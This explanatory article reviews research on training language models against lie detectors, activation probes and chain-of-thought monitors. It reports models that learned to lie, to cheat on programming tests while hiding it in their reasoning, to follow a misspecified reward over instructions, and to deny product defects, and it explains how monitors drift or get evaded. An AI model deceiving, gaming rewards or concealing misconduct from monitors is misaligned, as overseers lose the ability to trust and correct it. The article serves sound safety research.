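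Checking answers at random would avoid this problem. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, a detector that catches 80% of lies, with 1% false alarms, requires about 54,600 expert labels for 120,000 answers. If the experts instead checked that many answers chosen at random, they would cover 45.5% of the total, and a lie would earn 0.64 on average, less than the truth earns. This holds for every kind of lie, because every answer is equally likely to be checked. Random checks that catch 45.5% of lies can therefore deter lying better than a fixed detector that catches 80%.

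Random checks are less practical when lies are rare. If only 10% of answers are lies, the same detector flags about 9% of all answers. Checking a random 9% instead would leave the average lie worth 1.73, so the model would do better by lying. The detector makes much better use of the experts' time, provided the model doesn't adapt to it.

Good detectors produced honest models even though an uncaught lie always earned more reward than the truth. One reason is that the models never received the detector's verdicts directly. A reward model scored those that learned from their own attempts, and it had to use the labelled examples to learn which lies the detector missed. Better detectors missed fewer lies, so it had fewer such examples to learn from.

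Cundy and Gleave tested this with a more capable reward model, which learned from the exact reward of every reply. It recognised about 55% of uncaught lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Over the same range, the share of lies among the trained model's answers fell from about 90% to 25%. The researchers think this drop is too steep for this explanation alone. Models trained with the more capable reward model also needed a better detector to become honest. According to the appendix, their turning point was a detection rate of about 75%, compared with 60% for models trained with the ordinary reward model.

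### The starting model and the source of examples

The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model measures the drift by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average over the new model's answers of

ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability).

Training then maximises reward − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, if one answer earns one point more than another, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving it over the other by e^(1/β). That factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the experiment's standard setting, and would be 2.7 at β = 1. A strong penalty therefore keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, which helps if that behaviour is honest, and the starting model in these experiments seldom lied.

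The source of the training examples also mattered. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from a fixed dataset of preferred and rejected replies. In GRPO, the algorithm from the experiments with imperfect verifiers, it learns from the scores of its own new answers. If one of those answers is a lie that scores well, GRPO reinforces it, and later answers can build on it. DPO doesn't provide this feedback because it doesn't score new answers from the model during training.

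| Training method | Lies caught by the detector | Drift penalty | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | standard | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | standard | 93% |
| GRPO | about 70% | weak | about 90% |
| GRPO | about 70% | strong | close to 0% |
| DPO | 82% | standard | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | any strength tested | under 10% |

Before this training, the Llama model lied in 22% of its answers. DPO kept the lying rate under 25% at all realistic detection rates. With GRPO, the drift penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies than when it caught about 70%.

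The detector was still of some use even against the model that lied in 93% of its answers. The model's answers scored below the cut-off used in training, but many still scored higher than honest replies. A lower cut-off would have caught these, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

False alarms can do damage if the developer penalises every flagged answer without asking an expert. In preliminary tests, this shortcut saved about 48,600 expert labels and still produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80–90% of lies. Above 90%, where the detector also flagged many truthful replies, lying became more common again.

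Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on fixed data, applying a strong drift penalty, and keeping a separate monitor out of training so that it remains useful for validation. But their evidence comes from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they used a formula in place of human reviewers. This training could work better or worse on larger models. Detectors were slightly more accurate on them, but a larger reward model may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

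### Detectors that fail for other reasons

In that experiment, the detector always read the original model's activations, so training could affect its verdicts only by changing the text. Reading the activations of the model being trained creates another problem, because training changes them even when the reward doesn't depend on the detector.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and never used it in the reward. In ten runs on logic puzzles, the model ended up claiming that statements followed from the given rules when they didn't. Given a random pair of statements, one that followed and one that didn't, the probe still had a 92–99% chance of ranking them correctly. But its scores had shifted, so with the old cut-off it misclassified 55–98% of the statements that didn't follow. It needed a new cut-off even though nobody had trained against it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*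 (2026) also finds that probes drift as a model continues to train, and concludes that anyone who monitors such a model with a probe must recalibrate it. The paper describes a different kind of failure in which newly fitted probes lose accuracy too, which indicates that the information itself is gone.

A probe can also seem to fail because of the examples used to fit it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Google's Gemma-2-9B in a game where it had to tell an ally whether a secret value was 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. After training, it lied to the rival every time. A probe for the true value, fitted only on conversations with the ally, ranked pairs of rival conversations correctly 0.6% of the time, so its scores were almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation ranked the pairs correctly 100% of the time, using the same activations.

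When the model talks to an ally, the true value and the answer it should give are the same. A probe fitted to those conversations may learn either one, but the two are opposites when the model talks to a rival. The game shows that the 0.6% alone isn't enough to conclude that training taught the model to hide the truth, though it doesn't show what happened in other reported failures. The prompt stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have just read a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many examples to learn from.

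*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five checks on a trained model. The developer first applies the original probe, then fits a new probe of the same kind, fits a more flexible one, tries another layer of the model, and finally has a different model read the text. If a newly fitted probe works where the old one failed, the information is still in the model.

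In these experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward. It became much less reliable when the training algorithm could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, even in runs where the unwanted behaviour became rarer. New linear probes recovered the information in most settings. In an experiment to reduce sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the original probe's ranking accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.1%, while a new probe's was perfect.

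These levels show what has happened to the information, but not why the old probe failed. To find the cause, a developer can repeat the training run without the probe in the reward. If the probe deteriorates just as much, including it in the reward did not cause the failure.

### The dispute over written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use another language model to check it for signs of misconduct. Penalising those signs in training is controversial. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the tools they use to find out how the model produced it.

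The main evidence for this view comes from an OpenAI study by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed cheating, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. Such training can leave a developer worse off than no penalty, because the misconduct continues and the monitor no longer detects it. The researcher John Wentworth makes the same objection to training on final outputs, since rewarding outputs that look good also rewards bad ones that look good.

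Defenders of such training reply that some goals are hard to specify by behaviour alone. Neel Nanda gives the example of whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. A comment on Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that if a model has an acceptable way to do well on the task, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than the acceptable behaviour is to learn, but that it must be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well.

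This argument helps reconcile the results. In Baker and colleagues' study, the model could earn the task reward by cheating on problems that may have been hard for it to solve honestly. In Cundy and Gleave's study, truthful answers were always easy to give, and a strong detector or a strong drift penalty was enough to make the model favor them.

The same comment warns against repeatedly refitting a probe during training, because this could produce models that are hard to probe at all. An experiment by Fel and colleagues supports this concern. It compared rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of the starting model with rewards from continually updated probes. The frozen-copy rewards led to less harmful answers at the same level of usefulness and left the trained model easier to monitor.

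Nanda describes the prevailing convention as training on a model's behaviour while leaving its chain of thought alone and ignoring its internals. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, fits the first part, since it rewards answers that an AI judge rates highly. The interpretability company Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, has departed from the convention. Its paper *Features as Rewards* reports that rewards based on probes reduced a model's false statements, and that the same probes still worked as monitors afterwards.

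A model's chain of thought can become less informative even without a monitor in training. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models, with no monitor, on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. By the end of training, the models followed the reward instead of the instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. In the word-limit task, the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, but the answers could be three times too long.

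Yan and Hewitt improved monitoring by making the reward explicit. They had a language model examine answers from the training run, along with their rewards, and describe what the reward seemed to favour. When they added this description to the prompts and trained again, the models discussed the actual reward in their reasoning. Monitoring scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. These rewards conflicted with the instructions more openly than most accidental mistakes would, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

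### Restoring a monitor that had stopped working

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) showed that further training can partly reverse the loss. The method rewards reasoning that helps predict the output, without using a monitor or labels for good or bad behaviour. The model writes several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. The method compares each output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the reasoning in the group. If these are 80% and 20%, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, before dividing by the output's length. If the reasoning gives no information about the output, the score is zero.

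The method also limits how much the model can change its output for a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, the model could score well by giving its words new meanings.

The experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that earlier training against a monitor had taught to cheat on programming tasks without showing it. A frozen monitor read only the model's reasoning, and hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

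| Programming tasks | Before | After, with the limit | After, without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor flagged (recall) | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With the limit in place, unflagged cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, as training shifted it towards reasoning that led to correct code. The two recall figures also cover different sets of programs, because the model no longer cheated in many cases where it had before. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating programs.

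In another test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-service agent. Training on documents about concealment and monitoring, rather than penalties on its reasoning, had led it to deny product defects and make its reasoning less revealing. The new training reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations about defective products, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Unflagged denials therefore fell from about 34% of these conversations to under 2%.

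The researchers deliberately created the problem in both models. They have not yet shown that the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger systems, or that the recovered recall would last if the models were trained against a monitor again.
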